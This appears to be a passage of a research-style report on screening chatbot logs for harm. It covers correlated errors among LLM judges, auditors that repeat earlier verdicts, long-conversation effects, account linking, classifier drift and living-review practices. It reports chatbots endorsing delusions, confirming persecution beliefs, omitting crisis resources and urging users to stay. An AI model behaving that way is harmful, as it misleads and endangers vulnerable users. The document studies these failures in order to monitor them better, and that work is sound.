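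### When readers make the same mistakes

Companies often ask for a second opinion to make a verdict more reliable. The second opinion adds less if both readers tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose half of a batch of flagged transcripts are harmful, and each of two readers has 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate. If one reader calls a transcript harmful, there is a 90% chance that it is. The table shows the chance when both readers call it harmful. A correlation of 0 means their mistakes are unrelated, and 1 means they always make the same mistakes.

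| Correlation between mistakes | Harmful transcripts that both miss | Chance that a transcript is harmful if both flag it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 98.8% |
| 0.56 | 6% | 93.4% |
| 1 | 10% | 90% |

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the 0.56 in the middle row. They had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two replies in 400 pairs, and each chose correctly 91% to 93% of the time. But they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Some of those shared mistakes may be errors in the human labels, which would make the models look more alike than they are.

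On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, the three models were right 71% of the time on average, and their mistakes had a correlation of 0.60. A majority vote was right 68% of the time, so voting didn't help.

Researchers can express the loss as the number of independent readers that a panel is worth. For *n* readers whose mistakes have an average correlation of ρ, it is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between models was 0.39, so the panel was equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent readers. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Nine equally accurate independent readers would almost never have all agreed on a wrong answer.

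Choosing models from different companies may help, but the evidence is mixed. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used a panel of judges to check product labels, the correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. Among the strongest models, Hossain and colleagues found nearly the same correlation between Google's Gemini models (0.40) as between models from different companies (0.42). Adding weaker models did more to diversify the errors. On the safety pairs, adding five small open-weight models to six strong ones raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 67% to 71%.

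Some blind spots seem common to most language models. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), a companion study to the census, tested judges on pairs of medical notes that differed by one error. When the error was something added or altered, judges scored the flawed note lower than the correct one in 79% to 94% of pairs. When it was an omission, they did so in only 50% to 63%, where guessing would give 50%. Rewording the prompt or taking several votes didn't solve the problem.

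A log reviewer could face the same difficulty. In the Ash audit, for example, a chatbot calmed a user who wanted to self-harm but never mentioned a crisis line. That failure is an omission, so no passage in the transcript shows it. The researchers had some success when they had the model list the facts established in the consultation and then check the note for each one. The best version caught 37% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6% of the complete ones. A log reviewer could similarly list what a safe reply must include and have the model check for each item.

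### A second model as reviewer

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, October 2026) compared reviews by the model that had written a text with reviews by other models. According to Song's logs, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts and planted five errors in each. Song ran 900 review sessions under ten conditions, using Claude and three models from other companies.

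Two separate reviews by Claude together found 64 of the 150 errors (42.7%). One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 (56.7%), and both models missed the other 65.

GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. On the 29 texts where Song could compare them, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. The scoring may also have favoured GPT-5.4, because software matched the reviews to the planted errors partly by Korean keywords, and most of Claude's reviews in that run were in English.

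The two models still tended to miss the same errors. In the mixed pair, Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. If they had found errors independently, together they would have found about 96 instead of 85.

Moreover, Song counted an error if either model found it, whereas an item has to get through both passes of a review. Only 35 of the 150 errors were found by both models. A verifier that is shown a suspected error would presumably confirm more than it would find unaided. But a team that wants a second model to catch what the first misses should have it screen the whole log too, which costs more, and not just check the first model's flags.

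### Auditors that repeat the first verdict

Showing the second reader the first reader's conclusion can make matters worse. Arslan (2026) tested this in *Audit Without Verification* with a simulated supply chain in which six AI agents each handled one step, such as manufacturing or freight, and filed a report. Arslan planted a defect at one of the first five steps. An auditor, a different language model, then had to name that step.

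An agent that noticed something wrong could name the step it suspected. In about 60% of the runs with GPT-4.1 mini as the agents, no agent named the right step. When the auditor read the reports from those runs, it found the right step only 4.1% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing among the five steps. When it read the original documents instead, it found the right step 60.3% of the time. The auditor could evidently find the defect, but it adopted the agents' suspicions when it read their reports.

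Arslan also ran the chain without any defect. In the 7,996 runs in which no agent raised an alarm, the auditor didn't either. But when an agent raised a false alarm, the auditor blamed an innocent company in 34% of runs with one agent model and 63% with the other.

Arslan then deleted only the line in each report that named the suspected step. The auditor's accuracy rose from 4.1% to 45.2% where the agents had been wrong, but fell from 70.5% to 55.7% where they had been right. Stronger auditors had the same weakness. In a sample of runs where the agents had been wrong, GPT-5 found the right step 5% of the time with the line and 28% without it.

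By these figures, hiding the first verdict gives better results unless that verdict is right more than about three quarters of the time. In Case B, only about 2% of the first pass's flags are right. The exact break-even point would differ for judging harm, because that is a different task from naming a faulty step. But with so many false alarms, a company has good reason to hide the flag from the second reader, or to mix flagged and unflagged transcripts so that the reader can't infer it.

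A reader may also investigate less after seeing an account of what happened. Setia and colleagues gave a third judge both the transcript and the tools for inspecting the environment. It used the tools 12.6 times per episode, compared with 24.1 for the judge without the transcript, and it caught fewer harms than the other two judges combined. The researchers recommend keeping those two judges' verdicts separate and examining the cases where they differ.

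The census avoided this kind of deference by instructing its reviewers to refute each candidate. Claude Opus 5 rejected 91% of the candidates it reviewed, even though it had proposed all the candidates itself. This instruction protects against false alarms, but the clinicians' judgements suggest that it may also lead reviewers to discard many real failures.

### The case for a second pass

A second pass can still be useful without new evidence. In the Ash audit, psychologists found no real risk in about three quarters of the flagged sessions they read, and someone has to remove false alarms like these before a company acts on them. A careful team can also avoid many of the problems above.

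Written criteria make readers more consistent. In the companion study, two models that graded the importance of medical details without a rubric agreed barely more than chance, scoring 0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. With a written rubric, the score was 0.66, although the models and the details weren't the same. Even wrong criteria can make readers more consistent, since two readers can apply an overly strict rule in the same way.

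A team can also require the reader to quote the passage that shows the harm. Anyone can then check that the passage exists and that the surrounding conversation doesn't change its meaning. Fox and colleagues released evidence from the consultations for all 618 findings, so people who distrust the panel can judge for themselves. Quotation helps least with omissions, because a reader can quote the user's need but not the reply that should have followed.

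Readers from different model families are useful even if their average verdict is no better, because their disagreements indicate which cases people should read. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 disagreed on 812 of the 5,898 candidates, or about a seventh. People could have settled those, but they would also have needed to read a random sample of the cases on which the models agreed, to find mistakes that both made.

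Human reviewers should judge each case before they see any model's answer. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project to label what texts reveal about their speakers, showed annotators the model's labels only after they had made their own initial judgements. The comparison was still useful, because in several cases the model's labels captured something the annotators had overlooked. For a conversation log, the sample should include transcripts that the second pass confirmed as harmful, transcripts that it rejected, and some that are known to be harmless. Otherwise a reviewer who labels everything harmful would appear perfectly accurate.

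Facts from outside the transcript are the most valuable addition, but they exist for only some kinds of harm.

| Possible harm | What could settle it | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot reveals someone's identity number | The text, and a record showing whose number it is | How much damage the disclosure could do |
| A medical note describes an examination that never happened | A recording of the consultation | Whether the error could affect treatment |
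| An agent falsely claims to have issued a refund | The payment database | Whether it misled the customer badly enough to count |
| A chatbot leaves out a necessary warning | The text, once someone has decided what the reply had to include | Which warnings were necessary |
| A chatbot encourages a delusion | Facts about the user's life, in some cases | Whether the reply was sympathy or endorsement |

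In the census, the strict panel was more likely to verify allegations that a reader can usually check against what people said. It verified 32% of alleged errors in doses or measurements and 25% of alleged fabrications, but only 6% of alleged omissions and 5% of complaints that text was under the wrong heading. In the re-reviewed sample, the share of misplaced text that counted as an error rose from 4% to 88% with the lenient instruction.

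An error that is hard to verify can still be serious. The panel verified under 5% of the alleged cases of a scribe recording a plan or possibility as definite or already done, but one it did verify was a heart tracing recorded as performed when the clinic had yet to arrange it. A company that counts only the harms a strict second pass confirms will tend to report those that are easiest to check, which may not be the worst.

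### An experiment that would settle how much it adds

None of these studies directly measures what a second pass adds to the screening of real logs. Setia and colleagues come closest, but they compared judges on test episodes, many of which they had designed to be harmful.

A company that runs AI agents could do the experiment on its own log if it saved the state of the files and databases that each agent changed. It would draw a random sample of the transcripts that its first pass flagged, along with some harmless transcripts and some with planted harms. Several reviewers would then judge every transcript under the same written instruction:

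1. The model from the first pass rereads the transcript.
2. A model from another family rereads it.
3. The model from the first pass inspects the saved files and databases as well.
4. The model from the other family does the same.

Each reviewer would judge the transcripts twice in separate sessions, once with the first pass's verdict and once without it. People who had all the evidence but none of the verdicts would provide the reference standard. The company could then calculate each reviewer's recall and false positive rate, and see how much of any improvement came from a second reading, a different model, new evidence or hiding the earlier verdict. It could repeat the test with a stricter instruction to see how much the results depend on the wording.

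The experiment can be fairly small if the effect is large. If new evidence raised recall from 60% to 78%, the same difference as between the transcript judge and the environment judge, about 100 harmful transcripts would give the experiment roughly an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting an improvement of five percentage points could take more than a thousand. For harms that no file or database can confirm, the reference standard would be other people's judgement, so the experiment could measure only how closely each reviewer agreed with them.

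## Can harm be judged from one transcript and by fixed criteria?

An abstract reports the findings of a finished study, and the collection of abstracts is fixed because reviewers search the databases on a set date. A logged conversation can resume later in a new window, and many of its effects take place outside the transcript, in the user's life. The log also keeps growing while the models, the users and the company's rules change.

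### Potential harm and actual harm

Sharma and colleagues couldn't observe most of the harm they were looking for, which was distorted beliefs, value judgments and actions, so they rated Claude.ai conversations for the potential to cause it. If the assistant writes a message ending a relationship, for example, a reader can't tell whether it harmed the user without knowing what the user values and whether the user sent it. The researchers compare the assistant to a doctor, who controls a patient's access to drugs and much of what the patient understands about an illness. This power creates a potential for harm, but whether the patient is harmed depends on how well the doctor's decisions serve what the patient wants.

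Sometimes a transcript does show what happened next. When Claude Opus 4.5 rated a conversation's potential as moderate or severe, it also looked for markers of actual harm. For reality distortion, one marker was that the user had acted on a false belief, for instance by confronting a supposed conspirator. For the other two forms, the markers included regret and resentment, such as users saying "it wasn't me" about a message the assistant had drafted.

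Opus found markers of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of the conversations, or about 720, and of actual action distortion in 0.018%, or about 270. It found no markers of actual value judgment distortion. Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably lower bounds. Someone who regrets sending a message has little reason to tell the chatbot, and someone with a false belief may never realise it is false. Most of the users who had acted on distorted beliefs still held them when the conversation ended.

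The figures are lower bounds only if Opus identified the markers correctly. About 7,200 conversations had moderate or severe potential for reality distortion. If Opus wrongly detected a marker in 5% of those without one, these errors would account for nearly half of the 720 conversations counted as having a marker.

A company that wants to correct its chatbot can sensibly measure the potential for harm, because that depends largely on what the chatbot wrote. This potential is a much weaker basis for concluding that a particular person was harmed.

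### Conversations of a hundred exchanges

Many of the worst conversations in the Claude.ai study ran for 30 to 100 exchanges, and some were longer. In the group about persecution, users typically started with a suspicion about a colleague or a technical glitch. The assistant confirmed it, the users treated the confirmation as proof, and the supposed conspiracy grew to include relatives, police or intelligence services. Conversations in most of the groups with reality distortion potential escalated like this. Screening one message at a time might turn up only a user asking whether a remark was odd and an assistant agreeing that it was.

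Some of the study's criteria can't be applied to a single message. On the scale for value judgments, asking for the assistant's opinion "occasionally" counts as mild, "regularly" as moderate, and "systematically" as severe. A reader can judge this frequency only from the whole conversation. Excerpts are less misleading about how conversations with value judgment potential develop, because most of them stayed at about the same level throughout.

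Chatbots can also behave worse as a conversation gets longer. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledges that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first and then, many messages later, give an answer that violates its safeguards. Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, tested this with the conversations of 18 people who had reported psychological harm from chatbots. They gave models part of a conversation and scored the next reply. When a user had expressed suicidal thoughts, the models failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time, and this rose to 41.1% when the researchers added 350 earlier messages. Selection could explain part of the increase, since only very long conversations have 350 earlier messages to add. Still, a company that screened only the start of each conversation to save money would probably be checking the part where its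 chatbot behaves most safely.

It is easier to decide whether a conversation contains a risk than to say where the risk begins. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) reports almost perfect agreement between a safety system and human annotators on whether a conversation contained a risk. The system's sensitivity was lower for individual turns, largely because it and the annotators placed the start of the risk at different points. This difference has little effect on a count of risky conversations but is a serious problem for a chatbot that has to respond in time. The system did no worse on conversations of 11 to 18 turns than on shorter ones, but that is little evidence of how it would perform on conversations of a hundred turns.

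Testing a screen on excerpts can hide errors caused by missing context. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied 391,562 messages from 19 users who had reported harm. Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the average was 82, so a minority of very long conversations held most of the text. A language model labelled each message using the three messages before it as context. Its labels matched the majority label of human annotators, who had read the same context, 77.9% of the time. If a message's meaning depended on something said fifty messages earlier, the people and the model could have agreed on the wrong label.

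### A private code

The user who discussed self-harm with the Ash chatbot in a private code used shapes and symbols for suicidal thoughts or a scar, and colours for the level of danger. Black meant thinking about it intensely, and red meant being about to do it. Later the user mentioned only the shapes and colours. The safety classifier detected no risk in those messages, but the chatbot had the explanation in its context, so it interpreted them correctly and offered crisis resources.

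A more sensitive classifier wouldn't have solved this, because "red" contains no sign of danger without the earlier turns. A team could make screening cheaper by cutting long conversations into overlapping sections, but the section with the word "red" might not include the explanation. Each section would then need a short list of facts established earlier in the conversation, including what each colour means.

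If the user had explained the code in an earlier session, even the complete transcript of the later one wouldn't have been enough. Moore and colleagues describe a user who asked a chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve its personality, then pasted the message into one new conversation after another. Someone who read only one of those conversations would see strange mystical prose at the start and wouldn't know how many times the user had already pasted it.

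Neighbouring sessions can also make a case look less serious. Stamatis and colleagues found three Ash users who received no crisis resources in a session. One of them received a hotline number two sessions later. Another had received resources a week earlier and received them again three days afterwards. If the researchers had judged users instead of sessions, at least two of the three cases might not have counted as failures. But the session is the better unit for judging how the chatbot responded, because a hotline number given three days later doesn't help someone who is in danger now.

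### Linking conversations by account

Rates change considerably with the unit. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave these estimates.

| Possible sign | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

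The shares of users are three to seven times as large as the shares of messages, because one worrying message in a week is enough to count a user. For suicide, the share of users also covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages includes implicit signs.

Grouping by account also multiplies false alarms. Suppose a user has 20 harmless conversations in a month and the screen wrongly flags 5% of harmless conversations. If one flag is enough to mark the account, this user has a 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, chance of being wrongly marked. Requiring three flags lowers the chance to about 8% if the mistakes are independent, but they may not be, since a crime novelist could trigger the same mistake every day. The stricter rule would also miss someone with a single, extremely serious conversation.

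An account also doesn't always correspond to one person. Families share accounts, and some people use several chatbots. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI missed the second account. In the Claude.ai study, some users cited other companies' chatbots as further proof of their own cosmic importance.

The greatest drawback of using longer histories is the loss of privacy. A single conversation might reveal a user's illness, but a year of them might also reveal the user's employer, marriage, debts and politics. Privacy restrictions limited Sharma and colleagues to single transcripts. For *DelusionEval*, Moore and colleagues released only sections of up to 20 messages, which eight team members had helped check for identifying details. They judged that they couldn't reliably remove such details from longer histories.

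OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a compromise that the company has tried. A specially trained model writes short factual notes about earlier signs of serious danger. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. In tests designed to resemble dangerous situations spread over several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. The notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some presumably contained errors, which could affect how ChatGPT treats those users in later conversations. OpenAI built the notes for live conversations, but a log reviewer could use similar ones in place of a user's full history.

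Another option is to read only what the chatbot wrote. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, a Microsoft study, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) screened replies for eight behaviours, such as claiming to have emotions or asking the user to stay for the chatbot's sake. A lightweight classifier selected likely cases and an LLM judge checked them. On replies that a person had labelled, precision averaged 86% and recall 76% across the eight behaviours. The researchers warn that no single detection is evidence of harm, and that companies shouldn't use detections to judge particular users or conversations. They propose tracking the behaviours over time instead.

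They tried this on 705 conversations from the people in *DelusionEval*. Once a behaviour had appeared, it was 3.6 to 7.3 times as likely as usual to appear in the next reply. The behaviours therefore cluster, but all the conversations came from people who had reported harm, so there was no comparison group for testing whether clustering predicts harm. Akpinar and colleagues say someone still has to compare such patterns with what happened to users.

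A chatbot's reply can show what a user meant. Ash's offer of crisis resources would have alerted a reviewer who had seen none of the user's coded messages. But this works only when the chatbot detects the danger. If Ash had missed the coded meaning, its reply might have looked ordinary.

### When the screen no longer fits the log

A company that replaces its model changes the harms in its log even if its users write the same things. In *DelusionEval*, Moore and colleagues gave the same conversations to successive OpenAI models, all now old. The share of replies with delusion-related behaviour, such as endorsing a false belief, was 32% for GPT-4 Turbo, about 50% for GPT-4o and 16% for GPT-5.4. Newer models weren't consistently safer, so a company can't assume that an upgrade has reduced the harm it needs to screen for.

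The screen can also fail. Many screens that take little compute work on the lists of numbers a language model produces from a text. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) shows that small updates to the model can make a toxicity classifier that relies on those numbers fail unnoticed. It recommends retraining the classifier after every model update and warns against relying on the classifier's confidence scores to detect the failure.

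Overall statistics may not reveal a new harm either. If a hundred users in a million start discussing a new method of self-harm, the average conversation hardly changes. *DriftGuard* (2026), which studies the moderation of toxic posts, therefore adds monitors that track changes in only the harmful material. These monitors detected shifts that a measure of overall change had missed.

The same screen can also perform differently on another product. On a small set of replies from people who had experienced delusions, about 97% of the flags from Akpinar and colleagues' two-stage system were correct. On conversations with Replika, a companion chatbot, an average of about 76% were correct across six behaviours, though the sample was small. Replika often narrated physical actions, such as a hug, and the researchers had left role-play out of their training data. The LLM judge alone flagged more than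 a quarter of Replika's replies for claiming a physical body, perhaps because it treated the role-play as literal.

Researchers put the usual terms in their titles and abstracts because they want reviewers to find their studies, but some AI users try to avoid notice. Someone seeking help with a crime has reason to avoid the obvious terms, and someone ashamed of suicidal thoughts may use a euphemism. If a company bans people for using certain phrases, others may learn to avoid them. The screen would then miss more harmful conversations and flag fewer, and the company could wrongly conclude that harm had declined.

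After each update, a team can rerun its screen on a saved set of known harmful transcripts to check whether the update broke the screen. The saved set can't show whether users have begun to write differently, so people also have to read a fresh control sample. In Case B, one person would need about eight months to read a sample large enough to support a claim of 90% recall, so repeating the reading every quarter would occupy nearly three people full-time.

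### A rising trend with several explanations

Sharma and colleagues applied their method to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025, to see how harm had changed over time. They used rated conversations because Anthropic keeps ordinary ones for only a limited time. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose over the period, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

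The researchers don't attribute the increase to Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released shortly before, because it unfolded over several months and an effect of the models alone should have appeared more suddenly. Conversations about risky subjects such as relationships became more common, but that can explain only part of the increase, because the rate also rose within those subjects. Users may have become more willing to confide in the assistant. The people who leave ratings may also have changed. For example, as models improved, fewer users may have complained about simple mistakes, leaving a larger share of ratings on personal conversations.

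A random sample of all conversations, rated the same way each month, would rule out that last explanation, but it couldn't separate a change in the model from a change in its users. To do that, a company could give the old and new models the same user messages, as in *DelusionEval* or the WildChat comparison.

### Why user ratings can't replace review

Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a larger share of thumbs up than the average conversation did, and this was true of all three forms. People often like an assistant that agrees with them or makes a difficult decision for them. Ratings cost a company almost nothing to collect, but if it reviewed only the conversations that users disliked, it could miss harmful ones.

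Ratings reflected the harm users recognised. Users gave unusually low ratings to conversations with markers of actual action or value judgment distortion, which often included expressions of regret. They gave above-average ratings to conversations with markers of actual reality distortion, presumably because they still believed what the assistant had told them. A company that reviewed only disliked conversations would therefore tend to miss users who didn't know they had been misled.

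High ratings don't prove that users prefer harmful replies. Users rated each conversation as a whole, and nobody knows how they would have rated a better reply.

One of Ash's three failures shows that a good rating can also be hard to interpret. The user praised Ash because the urge to self-harm had passed, although Ash hadn't mentioned crisis resources in that session. The conversation may have helped the user and still broken a sensible safety rule.

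### Harms recognised only after reading

Systematic reviewers fix their criteria before they see the studies, but someone reading a log may not know what to look for until they have read some of it. For example, few people would have listed "the chatbot writes a ritual message to preserve its personality" as a warning sign before users began asking for such messages.

In their study of the 19 users, Moore and colleagues based their criteria on the conversations. Five of them read samples from every log they had at the time, and read three logs in full. They proposed 53 categories of message, compared human labels with a model's over three rounds, and ended with 28 categories. This is a good way to describe unfamiliar harms, but categories that fit these 19 people may fit others less well. Moore and colleagues say their list describes what happened to these users and can't be used to tell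 delusional conversations from others.

Akpinar and colleagues fixed their eight definitions before they built a detector. This makes it harder to adjust their measurements to get a desired result, but the detector can't identify behaviours outside those definitions. A team can combine the two approaches by developing categories on one set of transcripts, fixing the definitions, and then measuring the categories on unused transcripts.

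Software can help with the first step by grouping conversations without being given a list of harms. In the Claude.ai study, the software turned the model's description of each conversation into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions had similar numbers. It then grouped the descriptions with k-means, which places a chosen number of centres among them, assigns each description to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

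The researchers were looking for users who treated the assistant as an authority, but one group contained users who did the reverse, placing themselves above the assistant and demanding that it address them by titles such as "Master". These conversations were in the results only because the classifier had misapplied its definition. Their number is therefore not a measure of how common the behaviour is, since a classifier that made fewer mistakes would have found fewer of them.

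When a team recognises a new kind of harm, it needs to write a new screening prompt and repeat the first pass over the whole log. Suppose the million transcripts in Case B contain 400 examples of the new harm. If the old screen flagged them at the same rate as harmless transcripts, about 5%, the team would find only about 20 by rereading the flagged transcripts. The other 380 would be among those it had discarded.

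To discover new harms, a team should also group a random sample of the whole log, including transcripts the screen would discard. Even then, a harm that has only one or two examples in the sample will usually be hidden in a larger group. Sharma and colleagues also found that the model's summaries of the groups didn't always match the conversations, so someone has to check a new category against the transcripts before the team adopts it.

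### What living reviews offer

When evidence keeps arriving, medical reviewers can conduct a *living* systematic review, in which they repeat the search at regular intervals and update their conclusions when new studies warrant it. *Optimizing process and methods for a living systematic review* (Butler, Hartmann-Boyce and colleagues, 2024) describes a Cochrane review of whether e-cigarettes help people stop smoking. The Cochrane review first appeared in 2014 and became a living review in 2020.

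The team searches on the first working day of each month and keeps each month's results separate. Two people independently screen the results within a week. An information specialist adds search terms as people invent new words for the devices, such as "vapes" and "pods". The team publishes a full update if new studies change a conclusion or how certain it is. A study of a new group, such as pregnant women, can also prompt an update.

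Reviewers can change the criteria of a living review, but they have to do so openly. When members of the public and policy experts convinced Butler and colleagues to study long-term e-cigarette use, the team published its intention before adding the outcome. *Mesenchymal stromal cells as a therapeutic intervention for COVID-19*, a protocol for another living review, commits the reviewers to recording in a public register the date and content of any change and the reason for it. The reporting guideline *Extension of the PRISMA 2020 statement for living systematic reviews (PRISMA-LSR)* recommends that authors number each version, cite the previous one, and describe and justify changes to the objectives.

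Most of this would work for logs.

| Practice in living reviews | Version for a log | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Search every month | Screen and sample each month's transcripts as a separate batch | People have to read a new control sample |
| Update the search terms | Revise the screening prompt as users' language changes | Some users change their language to avoid the screen |
| Announce new outcomes in advance | Publish new harm categories before counting them | Publishing the exact prompt may help people evade it |
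| Number each version | Give every count with the versions of the chatbot, screen and criteria | All three may change in the same month |

A company that changes its criteria also needs to measure at least one month under both the old and new ones, so that readers can compare results from before and after the change. Suppose it reports that 0.10% of transcripts were harmful in June and 0.16% in July, after broadening its definition. If the old definition also gives 0.10% for July, the new definition accounts for the whole increase. OpenAI warned in October 2025 that its definitions and tools were evolving, so later measurements might not be comparable with earlier ones.

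Living reviews take a lot of work, and Butler and colleagues report that more than half never publish an update. *How to update a living systematic review and keep it alive* advises reviewers to decide in the protocol when they will stop updating, for instance when the estimates are stable or the question no longer matters. A company can't use stable results as a reason to stop monitoring a chatbot that is still in use, because results for one model may not hold for the next. It could read smaller samples while little is changing and larger ones after a new release.

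Going back over old material is the repair that transfers least well to conversation logs. A reviewer who adds a search term can still find papers from ten years ago, but a company may have deleted last year's conversations to protect its users. Keeping everything in case someone later recognises a new harm would defeat that protection. A company could instead ask a random selection of users for permission to keep their conversations longer. The people who agreed might differ from those who refused, but the company would have some old conversations to screen again.
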